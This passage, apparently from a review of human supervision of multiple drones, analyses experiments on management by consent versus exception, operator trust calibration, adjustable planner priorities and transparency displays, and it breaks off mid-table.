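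An operator could drop the other task at once, but then drone 3 has to wait. Vetoing first and checking later isn't much better, because the operator would reject good routes along with bad ones, and each veto leaves a drone on a route that the planner had proposed replacing. An operator who waits to be sure may have to take over after the drone has turned.

Requiring consent doesn't guarantee that the operator checks the new route either. It only ensures that the operator presses a button before the route changes. An operator with three other drones waiting might approve the route after a one-second glance, and drone 2 would still fly over the crowd.

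### Wrong strikes with a 30-second veto

The four-UAV experiment on waiting times also recorded what operators did when part of the plan became wrong during the mission. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) gives the fullest account. Three people used each of the software's four versions.

| Version | What the software did |
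| --- | --- |
| Manual | Listed targets and times in a text table |
| Passive | Showed the same information on a coloured timeline |
| Active | Added warnings of busy periods and recommended delaying certain targets |
| Super active | Showed the timeline, and armed and fired weapons unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds |

The experiment tested whether operators would stop a planned strike that had been right when the mission started. It can't show whether people accept bad routes, because operators changed the UAVs' routes by hand in every version. Operators occasionally received a message, with a sound, that the commanders had removed a target from the orders. The target stayed in the UAV's plan until the operator acted. There were normally two chances for a wrong strike in the calmer session, which required less replanning, and three in the busier one.

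The super-active group did best on several measures. Its UAVs spent significantly less time waiting than the manual group's (p = 0.022). It also had the highest score in the busier session, but only its lead over the active group was significant (p = 0.032). In the calmer session, no group scored significantly better than another.

The 12 operators made eight wrong strikes in total, one in the calmer session and seven in the busier one. If every planned chance for an error arose, they erred on 4% of 24 chances in the calmer session and 19% of 36 in the busier one. The difference between the sessions was significant (p = 0.034), so a high rate of replanning probably contributed to the errors.

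The evidence about the versions is much weaker, and the differences between them were far from significant (p = 0.878). The manual group made the most of the eight wrong strikes, so the super-active group made at most three, though that was more than the passive or active group made. Mitchell and colleagues nonetheless emphasise in their summary that management by exception led to more strikes on friendly targets. "Friendly" is also too strong a word for this simulation, because the rule was only that the target was no longer in the orders.

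### How can the best version also make grave mistakes?

The scoring partly explains why operators accepted bad plans. An average target earned 45 points, and a wrong strike deducted 45. With about 1,000 points available, destroying something that the commanders had ordered the operator to leave alone lowered the score by less than 5% of the maximum. Bringing one UAV back to base 45 seconds late lowered it by the same amount.

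Suppose one operator destroys 18 average targets and makes one wrong strike, while another destroys 16 and makes none. Their scores, ignoring everything else, are

18 × 45 − 45 = 765 points

16 × 45 = 720 points

The operator who struck the wrong target still scores higher unless the penalty for that error is more than 90 points. Most commanders would presumably set it far higher. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that bombing the wrong target is probably much worse than missing a target, and recommend research on how serious these errors are.

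Automatic firing also produced the gains and the errors in the same way, because the UAV didn't wait for the operator. When a super-active user was busy elsewhere, the UAV still fired on time, even if the commanders had removed the target and the user hadn't reacted. In the other versions, a UAV that reached its target circled there until the operator acted, so a forgetful operator would miss the chance to destroy a target but wouldn't destroy the wrong one.

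Manual users therefore had to arm and fire the weapon themselves to make a wrong strike, yet they made wrong strikes more often than any other group. Mitchell and colleagues noticed that these users had developed a routine for scanning the table, the clock and the map, much as pilots scan their instruments. The routine kept the workload manageable but became automatic, so a user could carry out the next scheduled strike without registering that the orders had changed. Users also usually had little time between the message changing the orders and the strike.

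The favourable results for management by exception also need some caution, because automatic firing improved some of the measures directly. Waiting time included the seconds between a UAV being ready to fire and the operator telling it to fire. Automatic firing removes those seconds even if the operator works no faster.

The scores for situation awareness have the same problem. They came from observers' ratings of the time UAVs spent circling at missed or removed targets, entries into threat areas, missed targets and successful replanning. Automatic firing reduces circling and missed targets whether or not the operator understands the situation. Mitchell and colleagues had also tested awareness with questions in the chat window, but dropped those results because they didn't agree with the ratings. In their later paper, Cummings and Mitchell report the same p-values but attribute them to the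 chat questions. It is therefore doubtful whether the super-active group understood the situation better.

### Complacent or just busy?

Mitchell and colleagues think the super-active users became complacent and let the software fire without watching it closely. Cummings and Mitchell suggest automation bias as an explanation, meaning the tendency not to look for evidence against what a computer recommends.

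Mitchell and colleagues report 13 occasions when super-active users correctly cancelled an arming or firing action. The users pressed the veto button on only five. On the others, they often removed the target from the UAV's route, which took more steps. Mitchell and colleagues infer that users saw the routes as their own job and firing as the software's, and so were reluctant to interfere with firing.

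But the veto button appeared no more than 30 seconds before the action, so a user who responded to the commanders' message straight away would have removed the target before the button appeared. Using the route controls may have been a sign of promptness, and it dealt with the cause of the problem. The 13 cancellations also suggest that these users were fairly vigilant, since the three of them had 15 planned chances for a wrong strike, five each, and stopped most of them.

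Response times to the chat questions are also evidence against complacency. Super-active users answered about as slowly as manual users, and more slowly than the passive and active groups. If they had stopped watching the firing after handing it over, they should have had attention to spare. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that super-active users had to work harder to keep track of actions they weren't carrying out themselves. That may be true, but it fits poorly with the idea that they weren't monitoring those actions.

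As with ignored prompts, the records don't show why an operator missed a veto. A busy operator needs fewer tasks or a longer window, but a complacent one might let a longer window pass too. Sending the message at different times before the strike would help distinguish the two causes. If an extra minute eliminated most wrong strikes, lack of time was probably the main cause.

Some operators in the busier session became so overloaded that they stopped managing one of their UAVs. One left a UAV circling for more than seven minutes, and it missed its three remaining targets, but two of that operator's other UAVs followed their plans closely. Another operator tried to keep up with all four UAVs, but left one circling for nearly five minutes and also missed targets with the others. Cummings and Mitchell conclude that it was better to concentrate on fewer UAVs for a while.

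The effect of neglecting a drone depends on what happens when the operator doesn't respond to a proposed plan. Under management by consent, the drone doesn't start the new plan, which wastes its time. Under management by exception, it carries out whatever the planner proposes, so the operator has in effect approved every plan in advance. This does little harm when the plans are good, but it is dangerous when they are bad.

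### A recommendation that solves the wrong problem

Mitchell and colleagues expected the active version to give operators a moderate workload and good situation awareness. Studies in other fields had found that people did better collaborating with software than working by hand or leaving it to act alone. They cite *Graphical Interfaces for Cooperative Planning Systems* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1990), among other works, for this finding. In the busier session, however, the active group had the lowest scores and the longest waits.

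The software looked for times when several UAVs would need attention at once, highlighted them on the timeline and recommended delaying one of the targets. To follow the recommendation, the operator had to ask the commanders to move the deadline. The simulation decided each request at random:

chance of approval = 1 − e^(−t/450)

where t is the number of seconds left before the deadline. Operators didn't know the formula, only that early requests were more likely to succeed.

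| Time before the deadline | Chance that one request succeeds |
| --- | --- |
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 5 minutes | 49% |
| 1 minute | 12% |
| 10 seconds | 2% |

In the busier session, active users averaged 27 requests each, almost one a minute and more than any other group. They often kept asking until the last possible moment. Mitchell and colleagues attribute this to people's tendency to overestimate very small probabilities.

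Repeating a request was less foolish than the table makes it look, though. A reply took five seconds, so an operator could make 12 requests in the last minute, at 60, 55, 50 seconds and so on down to 5. If the simulation decided each one independently, the chance that at least one succeeded was

1 − e^(−(60 + 55 + … + 5)/450) = 1 − e^(−390/450) = 58%

An operator who persisted would therefore usually get the delay, but would spend a full minute on one deadline while the other three UAVs were unattended.

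A granted delay could also do harm. Under the original plan, each UAV arrived 30 seconds before its target's window for arming and firing opened, and the window lasted 30 seconds. If an operator delayed one target by a minute and the UAV waited for it, the UAV could reach its next target just as that target's window closed. The recommendation always removed the intended conflict but sometimes created another one later, and operators rarely considered the effect on later targets.

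This is probably the experiment's best example of operators accepting a planner's bad plan. The software recommended a change that was good for the next few minutes and not obviously wrong. The operators didn't have time to work out how it would affect the rest of the mission.

The highlighting made matters worse by drawing attention to conflicts up to 15 minutes away. The software's predictions were quite reliable for the next five minutes and much less reliable for 10 to 15 minutes ahead, but the timeline showed both the same way. According to Cummings and Mitchell, operators allowed for this difference when they had time, but treated all the predictions as equally likely when busy. Busy operators tried to fix the distant conflicts too, and neglected what the UAVs were doing at the time.

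Passive users had the same timeline without the warnings and recommendations, and they had average scores and made few wrong strikes. Mitchell and colleagues consider the passive version the most dependable of the four. Like the active group, some passive users watched the timeline so closely that they flew UAVs straight through threat areas on the map, so the recommendations can't be the cause of that fault.

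Each group had three people, so one or two users with bad habits could have determined the active group's result. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that the result may be specific to their design, which didn't limit how many future conflicts it highlighted. The active version isn't a proper test of management by consent either, because it stopped at level 4 on the automation scale, where the computer suggests an action but doesn't carry it out. Under consent, the operator could have approved the delay with one click instead of having to ask for it 27 times.

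In an earlier experiment with up to four UAVs, *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity*, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) varied the level of automation and the accuracy of the decision aid. According to Cummings and Mitchell's summary, performance and situation awareness were better under management by consent than under manual control or management by exception. Ruff and other colleagues found no difference between the levels of automation in a follow-up experiment in 2004.

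Cummings and Mitchell object that both experiments applied one level of automation to flying, navigation and the mission as a whole, which makes it hard to tell which job benefited. Their own experiment avoids this problem by varying only the help with the mission schedule, so it can't show which rule is better for routes.

### Checking too much, and misjudging what the software will do

Operators sometimes check an imperfect planner's output rather than accept it too readily. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) summarises a series of simulator experiments for the US Air Force. In one, participants chose routes for one or three vehicles, with three levels of automation. They took longer when the automation was high because they verified the routes from an aid they couldn't fully rely on.

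This response differs greatly from the one Mitchell and colleagues describe, which may be because the tasks differed. Ruff and Calhoun's participants had to choose a route, so checking the aid was part of doing their task well. The super-active users had to notice that a strike no longer belonged in the plan while they were working on something else. A planner's errors may be much easier to catch when the operator has asked for a plan than when the plan goes ahead in the background.

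Extra checking can be justified if the aid is wrong often enough, because it helps operators avoid bad routes. According to the summary, routing took longer, but the summary doesn't include the number of bad routes operators caught by checking, so it is impossible to tell whether the extra time was worthwhile.

In a later experiment in the series, participants first assigned new imaging tasks to the UAVs and then rerouted them. The experimenters set the automation to low or high for each job separately and varied the routing aid's reliability. Participants did both jobs faster when the two automation levels were similar than when one was high and the other low. High automation also left them more time to analyse images. Workload was fairly low, so the researchers repeated the experiment with harder and more frequent tasks. Similar levels again led to better performance on several tasks.

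Ruff and Calhoun interpret this as evidence of mode errors, in which people act on a false belief about how the automation is currently set. Such an error could easily make someone accept a bad plan. For example, if task assignments wait for approval but route changes take effect after 15 seconds, an operator who has just handled three assignments may turn to another UAV, assuming that a new route will also wait. The route then takes effect unchecked, even though the operator intended to check it and did not overtrust the planner.

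Mode errors may explain the results, but switching between two ways of working can also slow people down, even if they always know which one applies. Speed alone can't distinguish these explanations, so to show that mode errors were responsible, researchers would have to count actions that made sense only in the wrong mode.

### When another source contradicts the vehicle

An operator is more likely to question a plan if something on the screen contradicts it. Andersson and Othman (2026) tested this in *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, a master's thesis from Chalmers University of Technology. Their 33 participants watched video-based simulations of a ground vehicle carrying supplies, with a drone flying ahead as a sensor, and decided when to take over the vehicle.

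The experiment compared two levels of automation for the ground vehicle, not the drone. At the assisted-autonomous level, the vehicle sent the operator requests to take over. At the autonomous level, it operated without the operator's input. Neither level corresponds to consent or exception, because a request to take over is a request for help, not a proposed plan. The drone's pictures either agreed with the ground vehicle's own sensors or conflicted with them.

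Participants felt significantly more responsible at the assisted level, without a corresponding rise in mental workload. This is encouraging for keeping operators involved, but operators who feel more responsible don't necessarily catch more errors.

Conflicting pictures made participants more likely to intervene and didn't significantly increase their decision time. An intervention is right only if the vehicle was wrong, so this result doesn't show that a second source makes people better at rejecting bad plans. A drone 300 metres ahead of a vehicle travelling at 5 metres per second views each place a minute before the vehicle gets there. If a truck blocking the road drives off during that minute, an operator who trusts the drone's picture will wrongly overrule the vehicle.

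People who drove often or had a good sense of direction took longer over conflicts and were more confident in their own judgment. Gamers reported less mental workload and tended to decide faster. The thesis concludes that requests to take over, combined with clear information about how old the drone's pictures are, give operators the best conditions for good decisions. The results on responsibility and workload support the use of requests to take over. The indicator of picture age is a design proposal that came out of the experiment, so the experiment couldn't test it.

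### Routine work and rare failures

People often claim that more automation makes routine work easier but leaves people worse at handling failures. If so, the best rule for a planner depends on how often its plans are bad and how much harm they do.

Let q be the share of proposed changes that are bad, h the harm done by a bad change that takes effect, and d the cost of delaying a good one. Let m be the chance that the operator is too busy to answer in time. Assume that operators who do answer in time decide correctly under either rule. The average cost per proposal is then

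management by exception: m × q × h

management by consent: m × (1 − q) × d

Exception is the better rule if q × h is smaller than (1 − q) × d. The chance m multiplies both sides, so it cancels out. A busier operator therefore increases the expected harm under both rules without changing which one is better. If 2% of the planner's changes are bad, exception is better as long as a bad change does less than 49 times (0.98/0.02) as much harm as a delay.

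For a survey flight over empty fields, a bad route might waste a minute and a late approval 20 seconds. The bad route does only three times as much harm as the delay, so management by exception is clearly better. For a weapon, or a route over a crowd, the harm could be thousands of times greater. Cummings and Mitchell similarly doubt that management by exception is acceptable where a wrong automatic action would have severe consequences, but think that higher levels of automation may suit missions such as reconnaissance. Mitchell and colleagues mention the Patriot, an air defence missile system that crews often run at level 6. During the war in Iraq, Patriots shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people.

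The formula assumes that an operator who approves a plan has checked it, which makes consent look better than it is. If people approve a fraction a of the bad changes without noticing the problem, consent has an additional loss of a × q × h. Exception has a similar loss when an operator looks at a bad change and lets it pass. The manual group's wrong strikes suggest that this fraction can be substantial when people act out of routine.

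The experiments only partly support the common claim. As it predicts, Mitchell and colleagues' super-active group had shorter waits in routine work but made more wrong strikes than the two groups with intermediate automation. However, the group with the least automation made the most wrong strikes. In Ruff and Calhoun's first experiment, high automation slowed even routine work because people checked the automation. The firing software in the four-UAV experiment never malfunctioned; it carried out a plan that the operator had failed to update. That isn't quite an automation failure, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well people recover from one.

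Rare failures are hard to study in a laboratory. If one proposal in 500 is bad and a session contains 20 proposals, only about 4% of sessions will include a bad one (1 − 0.998²⁰), so researchers have to make problems much more common. Half of the cases in Andersson and Othman's experiment involved a conflict, and each of Mitchell and colleagues' operators had about five chances for a wrong strike in an hour. Participants have good reason to stay alert when problems are this frequent. An operator who has seen hundreds of good routes in a row has much less reason to, and would probably accept the next bad one more readily than these experiments suggest.

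## What makes an operator's trust match the planner's quality?

The aim is matched trust, which means that the operator accepts the planner's good plans and rejects its bad ones. Telling operators to trust the planner more would make them accept more of both, and telling them to trust it less would make them reject more of both. Researchers can measure matched trust by counting operators' decisions, provided they know which plans were good. In a simulator, they can plant the bad ones themselves.

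### Why a single percentage isn't enough

Suppose a planner proposes 100 plans, 80 good and 20 bad, and four operators with different habits each decide which to accept.

| Operator | Good plans accepted (of 80) | Bad plans rejected (of 20) | Correct decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepts everything | 80 | 0 | 80% |
| Accepts 80% at random | 64 | 4 | 68% |
| Checks, with some errors | 72 | 16 | 88% |
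| Rejects anything doubtful | 60 | 20 | 80% |

If 20 of a planner's 100 plans are bad, an operator who accepts every plan is right 80% of the time but catches none of the bad ones. An operator who rejects every doubtful plan, including all 20 bad ones and 20 good ones, is also right 80% of the time. If a study reports only the share of correct decisions, readers can't distinguish these two operators.

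The random operator accepts exactly as many plans as there are good ones, but doesn't tell good from bad. A simple measure of how well someone does this is

discrimination = share of good plans accepted − share of bad plans accepted

This is zero for the operator who accepts everything (100% − 100%) and for the one who accepts at random (80% − 80%). It is 70 points for the operator who checks and 75 for the one who rejects anything doubtful. The measure is not enough to tell which of these last two is better, because the stricter operator rejects 4 more bad plans but also 12 more good ones. That is worthwhile only if accepting a bad plan does more than three times as much harm as rejecting a good one.

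### Letting operators change what the planner optimises

When operators reject plans because they disagree with the planner's priorities, one remedy is to let them change those priorities. A planner scores plans with an objective function, usually a weighted sum of several goals. Suppose it compares two routes, and a lower cost is better:

cost = a × minutes of flight + b × minutes over houses

| | North route | South route |
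| --- | --- | --- |
| Minutes of flight | 4 | 7 |
| Minutes over houses | 3 | 1 |
| Cost if speed has priority (a = 1, b = 0.05) | 4.15 | 7.05 |
| Cost if avoiding houses has priority (a = 0.05, b = 1) | 3.20 | 1.35 |

The planner ranks the north route higher with the first weighting and the south route higher with the second, although the routes and the map are the same. If an operator who wants to avoid the houses can change the weights, the planner proposes the south route and the operator has no reason to reject it.

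Clare (2010), in *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, tested this remedy in OPS-USERS, the testbed in which four vehicles bid for tasks. The planner had five possible priorities: covering new ground, carrying out the operator's search tasks, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets and saving fuel. Each priority the operator selected had a weight of 1. Unselected priorities had a weight of 0.05, except destroying hostile targets, which had a weight of 0 when unselected.

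Thirty people took part, nearly all of them students. Ten had a planner with a fixed objective function, ten could select one priority at a time, and ten could select any combination. Each flew two 20-minute missions. The rules stayed the same in one mission and changed every five minutes in the other. In the mission with changing rules, operators at first had to search for targets and were not allowed to destroy any, but by the last five minutes their main goal was to destroy hostile targets.

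| Average over both missions | Fixed | Single choice | Multiple choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Targets found | 81% | 89% | 87% |
| Area searched | 60% | 62% | 64% |
| Questions about the mission answered correctly | 75% | 80% | 95% |
| Own performance, rated 1 to 5 | 2.90 | 3.15 | 3.80 |
| Own confidence, rated 1 to 5 | 2.60 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| Changes of priority per mission | – | 28.3 | 12.4 |

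No overall measure of mission performance differed significantly between these small groups. In the mission with constant rules, the fixed group found 72% of the targets and the other two found 87% and 84%. In the mission with changing rules, all three found about 90%. Adjustable priorities should help more when the rules change, so the gap under constant rules may well be due to chance.

The single-choice version did help with the narrow goal of finding new targets. In the first five minutes of the mission with changing rules, when that was the main instruction, its users found an average of 7.0 of the 10 targets, compared with 5.8 for the fixed group and 5.9 for the multiple-choice group.

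The multiple-choice group had better situation awareness than the fixed group on both of Clare's measures. The first was how accurately operators answered questions in the chat window, though there seem to have been only two questions per mission. The second was whether operators correctly relabelled unknown targets after a message revealed what they were. The fixed group did this for fewer than half of the unknown targets they found, and the multiple-choice group for about three-quarters. The groups did not differ significantly in the share of time that operators were busy.

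These results are less secure than their p-values suggest. Clare counts about 36 statistical tests, so one would expect about two significant results by chance. After a strict correction, the differences in situation awareness are no longer significant, but the multiple-choice group's ratings of its own performance and confidence are still significantly higher than the fixed group's.

The most reliable benefit is therefore that operators felt better about their work, but this doesn't show that their trust matched the planner's quality. Confidence that rises without a clear improvement in results could even lead operators to rely on the planner too much. Operators also weren't significantly more satisfied with the planner's plans when they could change its priorities. One multiple-choice user wrote of having to "trick it into doing things".

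An earlier experiment by Forest and colleagues, which Clare and colleagues summarise in a later paper on the same research, shows that people can prefer and trust an interface that doesn't produce the best plans. Six people planned missions in advance, with instructions to destroy valuable targets and finish quickly. By those two criteria, the best plans came from an interface that didn't let people change the weights. But people gave their highest ratings to the interface with the most control over the weights, and trusted its solutions more. They said afterwards that they had also considered other things, such as risk. Whether their trust was misplaced therefore depends on whether the plans are judged by the criteria in the instructions or by the participants' own.

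### Three forbidden strikes

Three participants in Clare's experiment destroyed a hostile target when the rules forbade it, and all three were in the single-choice group. The planner scheduled strikes for this group only if the operator selected them as the priority, and the operator also had to approve each launch. Each violation therefore required two wrong decisions by the operator.

Clare suggests that users may have concentrated too much on one goal, or that changing priorities more than twice as often gave them more chances to make a mistake. The result may also be due to chance. If three of the 30 participants were going to break the rule whichever version they used, the chance that all three would be in the same group is about 9%.

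The experiment's best evidence that operators correctly rejected bad proposals comes from the fixed group. Its members couldn't make the planner account for the ban, so it kept proposing forbidden strikes. All ten rejected at least one, nine rejected at least two, and nobody carried out a forbidden strike. The other two groups rejected one strike in total. Adjustable priorities thus spared operators most of the bad proposals, but may have given them less practice at catching them.

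Rejecting a strike with the "Cancel" button also changed the target's label from hostile to unknown, and many operators didn't change it back when the ban ended. Clare therefore left the fixed group out of the comparison of targets destroyed in that mission. A button that postponed the strike would have let operators reject the plan for the moment without losing the target's hostile label.

### Settings that don't say enough

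Operators can switch priorities on or off quickly, but they can't set how much one matters relative to another. In the example with two routes, selecting both priorities gives the north route a cost of 7 and the south route a cost of 8, so the planner chooses north. An operator who considers a minute over houses twice as bad as a minute of flight would want b = 2, which changes the costs to 10 and 9, so the planner would choose south. The operator could only get that route by deselecting speed, despite still caring about it.

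Clare and colleagues suggest trying high, medium and low settings, or letting operators rank the priorities. They avoided numerical weights because people tend to stay too close to the number they start from. Finer settings would also take longer to adjust, leaving less time to attend to the four vehicles.

Equal weights may not have equal effects. Three of the 20 people with adjustable priorities thought the planner favoured some of their selected priorities over others. This can happen even when the software works correctly. If the available plans score between 0.2 and 0.8 for coverage but between 0.48 and 0.52 for fuel, coverage will decide almost every comparison. An interface could show operators this imbalance by displaying how much each priority contributed to a plan's score.

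It is also unclear whether operators contributed anything beyond choosing better settings than the designers had. Clare acknowledges that comparing a fixed objective function with an adjustable one is unfair when the rules change. A fourth group, with a planner that switches its own weights when new rules arrive, could settle this. If that group did as well as the multiple-choice group, the benefit would come from the right weights, not from the operator's control over them.

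### Showing the planner's reasoning

An operator who can't change the planner's priorities may still judge its plans better if the display explains them. Researchers call this kind of explanation transparency, and many design displays with the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which has three levels. The first shows the software's actions and goals, the second adds its reasons, and the third adds its predictions and their uncertainty. For a detour, the three levels might show the route, the no-fly zone that ruled out the direct path, and the expected delay with a margin of error.

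Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, applied this idea to planning for several vehicles. For each mission, software recommended a best and a second-best plan, and the operator gave orders to the vehicles. Each participant worked with three levels of transparency, so differences between people could not explain a difference between the levels.

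Experiments that vary the software's transparency provide some of the most direct evidence about whether operators' trust matches its quality. The systematic review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* reports that greater transparency increased both correct acceptances and correct rejections in one experiment, and that a similar experiment replicated the improvement. Both increases matter because a display that only made the software more persuasive would raise correct acceptances but lower correct rejections.

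A later experiment, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, used a recommender that was right 75% of the time. Participants had to choose the best vehicle for a mission based on factors such as fuel consumption and the environment. They could follow the recommendation (Plan A) or choose Plan B. A more transparent display, which also explained how the recommender had made its calculations, helped participants use the recommendations more accurately. Telling them how confident the recommender was did not improve their accuracy. Reasons may help more than a confidence score because operators can check a reason, such as "I avoided the north because of strong wind", against what they know.

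Extra information doesn't necessarily slow people down. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, correct decisions took an average of 13.5 seconds with high transparency and 18.0 seconds with medium transparency, apparently because reading the reasons took less time than working them out. Workload ratings were also slightly lower with high transparency, at 53.0 against 57.6.

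In the same experiment, the software's reliability affected how much people said they trusted its advice, but transparency had no detectable effect. People with the more reliable software gave it an average trust rating of 3.14, compared with 2.30 among those with the less reliable software. This is a good result for matched trust, because the ratings followed the quality of the advice rather than that of the display.

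*Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) reports two studies in which trust rose with transparency but didn't rise further when the display also showed uncertainty. Showing uncertainty may still have helped operators match their trust to the plan's quality. For example, if it raised trust in a sound plan from 3 to 4 and lowered trust in a shaky one from 3 to 2, average trust would stay at 3.

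What trust is based on may matter as much as how high it is. *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* summarises a study by Hussein and colleagues that used a simulated swarm of drones. Trust that came mainly from the swarm's reliability made people rely on it more, whereas trust from transparency led to more correct rejections. This makes sense because operators can judge from a good record how often the software is right, but not whether it is right this time.

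### How much of the search should an operator see?

A path planner could display every point it sampled and every branch it evaluated, rather than only a few reasons. In *Transparent Path Planning For Uncrewed Air Traffic Management*, a dissertation from Delft University of Technology, Zou (2025) tested how well such displays help people understand a planner.

Forty staff and students without detailed knowledge of pathfinding took part. Half worked with Theta*, which searches a fixed grid, and half with Informed RRT*, a variant of RRT*. They could add and remove obstacles and watch how the path changed. At level 1, the display showed only the path and the area in which the planner could search. Later levels added the grid or sampled points, then the points the planner had explored, then the search tree, and finally an animation of the whole search. At each level, participants answered the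 same eight questions, such as whether the planner always finds the shortest path.

| Answers (160 per level for each planner) | Correct | Wrong | "Unable to answer" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Theta*, level 1 | 51 | 76 | 33 |
| Theta*, level 5 | 87 | 70 | 3 |
| Informed RRT*, level 1 | 75 | 59 | 26 |
| Informed RRT*, level 5 | 101 | 56 | 3 |

As the display showed more, people gave more correct answers but almost as many wrong ones as before. Most of the improvement corresponds to a fall in how often they said they couldn't answer. They also became more confident, even in their wrong answers. At level 5, people who worked with Theta* gave 54% correct answers with an average confidence of 75 out of 100, compared with 63% and 73 for Informed RRT*. This is a mixed result for matched trust, because operators who are confidently wrong about a route lack the reason to check it that they would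 have if they knew they didn't understand it.

Even the increase in correct answers may not be due entirely to the displays. Everyone saw the levels in the same order and answered the same questions five times, so practice probably helped. Zou kept the order fixed because each level contains all the information from the levels before it, and someone who had already seen the whole search couldn't forget it.

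More detail sometimes worsened people's understanding of the planner. With Theta*, 6 of 20 people correctly answered a question about the points the planner explores when shown level 3, but only 1 did at level 4. The display drew each point as a grid square, which led people to think the planner was exploring areas.

The RRT's randomness was less of an obstacle than Zou had expected. Participants understood Informed RRT* significantly better than Theta*, perhaps because the scattered points and growing branches make it obvious how the planner explores, but they couldn't necessarily predict its next path.

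Zou warns that showing the search process directly may overwhelm users, particularly during operations. But people unfamiliar with the planner often needed the full display to understand it. One solution is to show the whole search in training and much less of it during a mission. Zou's later experiment on supervising drone traffic supports this. The most useful information was how close a drone and a crewed aircraft would come to each other. Operators usually looked for details of the planner's inner workings when it failed to find a route.

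In that situation, the tree of a sampling-based planner can help the operator decide what to do, because it shows which areas are probably free of conflicts. With an RRT, the operator could use the tree to place a subgoal. Recording every stage of the tree can slow the planner considerably, so Zou recommends saving only the necessary data during the search and reconstructing the tree afterwards.

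Zou's experiment with the five levels measured understanding, not trust. Participants never had to accept or reject a route. Someone can understand how an RRT grows its tree and still not notice that a particular path crosses a crowd.

### Explanations that make wrong advice easier to accept

*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) did measure what people accepted, though in a task other than path planning. After an incident, 57 participants, all with some AI experience, each judged 20 alerts from software that detects cyberattacks on drones. The software was right about 14 of the alerts and wrong about 6.

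A third of the participants saw only the software's verdict. Another third had a dashboard with charts of the evidence behind the verdict, and the rest could question a language model that used the same evidence and answered in plain sentences.

Someone who accepted every verdict would have scored 14 out of 20, or 70%. The group without explanations averaged 62%, the dashboard group 74% and the conversation group 71%. Both kinds of explanation therefore improved accuracy, but only to about the level of accepting every verdict.

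The published averages allow a rough estimate of how the groups treated right and wrong verdicts. Let g be the share of right verdicts that people accepted and w the share of wrong ones. If every alert had only two possible answers, then

agreement = 0.7g + 0.3w

accuracy = 0.7g + 0.3(1 − w)

Subtracting the second from the first and rearranging gives

w = (agreement − accuracy + 0.3) / 0.6

| | No explanation | Dashboard | Conversation |
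| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement with the software | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Accuracy | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Right verdicts accepted (estimate) | 76% | 93% | 93% |
| Wrong verdicts rejected (estimate) | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| Correct first judgments kept when the software was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |

According to this estimate, the dashboard helped people accept right verdicts but not reject wrong ones. The conversation helped them accept right verdicts just as much, but left them worse at rejecting wrong ones than the dashboard did.

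The last row, which Nguyen and colleagues measured directly, is more worrying. It covers cases in which the software contradicted a participant's correct first judgment. People without explanations kept their judgment more than half the time, while people in the conversation group did so about one time in nine. The dashboard group also gave up many correct judgments. Its estimated rejection rate can still equal that of the group without explanations if the dashboard led some people to reject wrong verdicts they had accepted at first.

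Nguyen and colleagues think the language model's fluent answers may have made its advice easier to accept without checking the evidence. This is plausible, but their significance tests compare all three groups at once, which doesn't establish a difference between the dashboard and the conversation. For most of the reliance measures, the test statistics also look too large for 57 people with such varied results, and the p-values are probably too low.

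Trust ratings barely reflected how often people abandoned correct first judgments. The average rating was 4.20 for the dashboard and 4.23 for the conversation, although people kept 29% of those judgments in one group and 11% in the other.

As a remedy, Nguyen and colleagues propose making people check a specific piece of evidence before they can agree with low-confidence advice. A route planner could require the operator to touch the point where a new route comes closest to a no-fly zone before accepting it. Someone supervising four drones couldn't do this for every route, so the planner would have to require it only for doubtful ones. That works only if the planner can detect which routes are doubtful, and it can't if the danger is a crowd missing from its data.

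### High trust ratings without a test of trust

*A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response* (Saha, Jagadeesha and colleagues, 2026) reports an average trust rating of 4.64 out of 5 for an AI assistant that uses a vision-language model, which can interpret both images and text. In a task lasting about five minutes, seven people monitored a simulated drone on a disaster-response mission, with and without the assistant's guidance.

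The trust rating came from two questions, on whether the assistant's support felt reliable and whether its behaviour was predictable. With the assistant, average ratings of mental demand, effort and frustration were each about one point lower on a five-point scale. Saha and colleagues describe the evaluation as preliminary and advise caution.

Even with 700 participants, a rating of 4.64 wouldn't show that trust matched the assistant's quality. The rating would be appropriate if the assistant's advice was nearly always right, but would indicate dangerous over-reliance if much of it was wrong. Saha and colleagues didn't measure whether the advice was right or whether participants followed it, so their results fit both possibilities.

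A short task also gives people little chance to find out how good the advice is. Suppose 10% of an assistant's advice is wrong and each person receives five pieces. Then about 59% of people (0.9⁵) will receive no wrong advice. They could honestly give the assistant the highest rating for reliability, but the experiment would not show how they respond to wrong advice. To measure that, the experimenters would have to plant wrong advice and record whether each participant followed it.

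## Who should decide when the control mode changes?

The control mode can change during a mission. An operator may want to draw routes while the airspace is quiet and need the planner ten minutes later, when several drones need detours at once. If the operator decides when to change modes, researchers call this adjustable autonomy, or adaptable automation. In adaptive automation, the system decides, using mission events or measurements of the operator. In mixed initiative, either the operator or the system may propose or make the change.

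### One overloaded operator, three arrangements

Suppose an operator is supervising four drones in manual mode when the authorities close a large area of airspace, and three of the drones need detours at once. Drawing a detour takes 60 seconds, while getting one from the planner and checking it takes 20. The operator starts drawing the first detour straight away.

| Who changes the mode | What happens | All three detours ready after |
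| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | The operator draws all three detours | 180 s |
| The operator | After drawing one detour, the operator sees two drones still waiting, spends 10 seconds changing the mode and gets both routes from the planner | 110 s |
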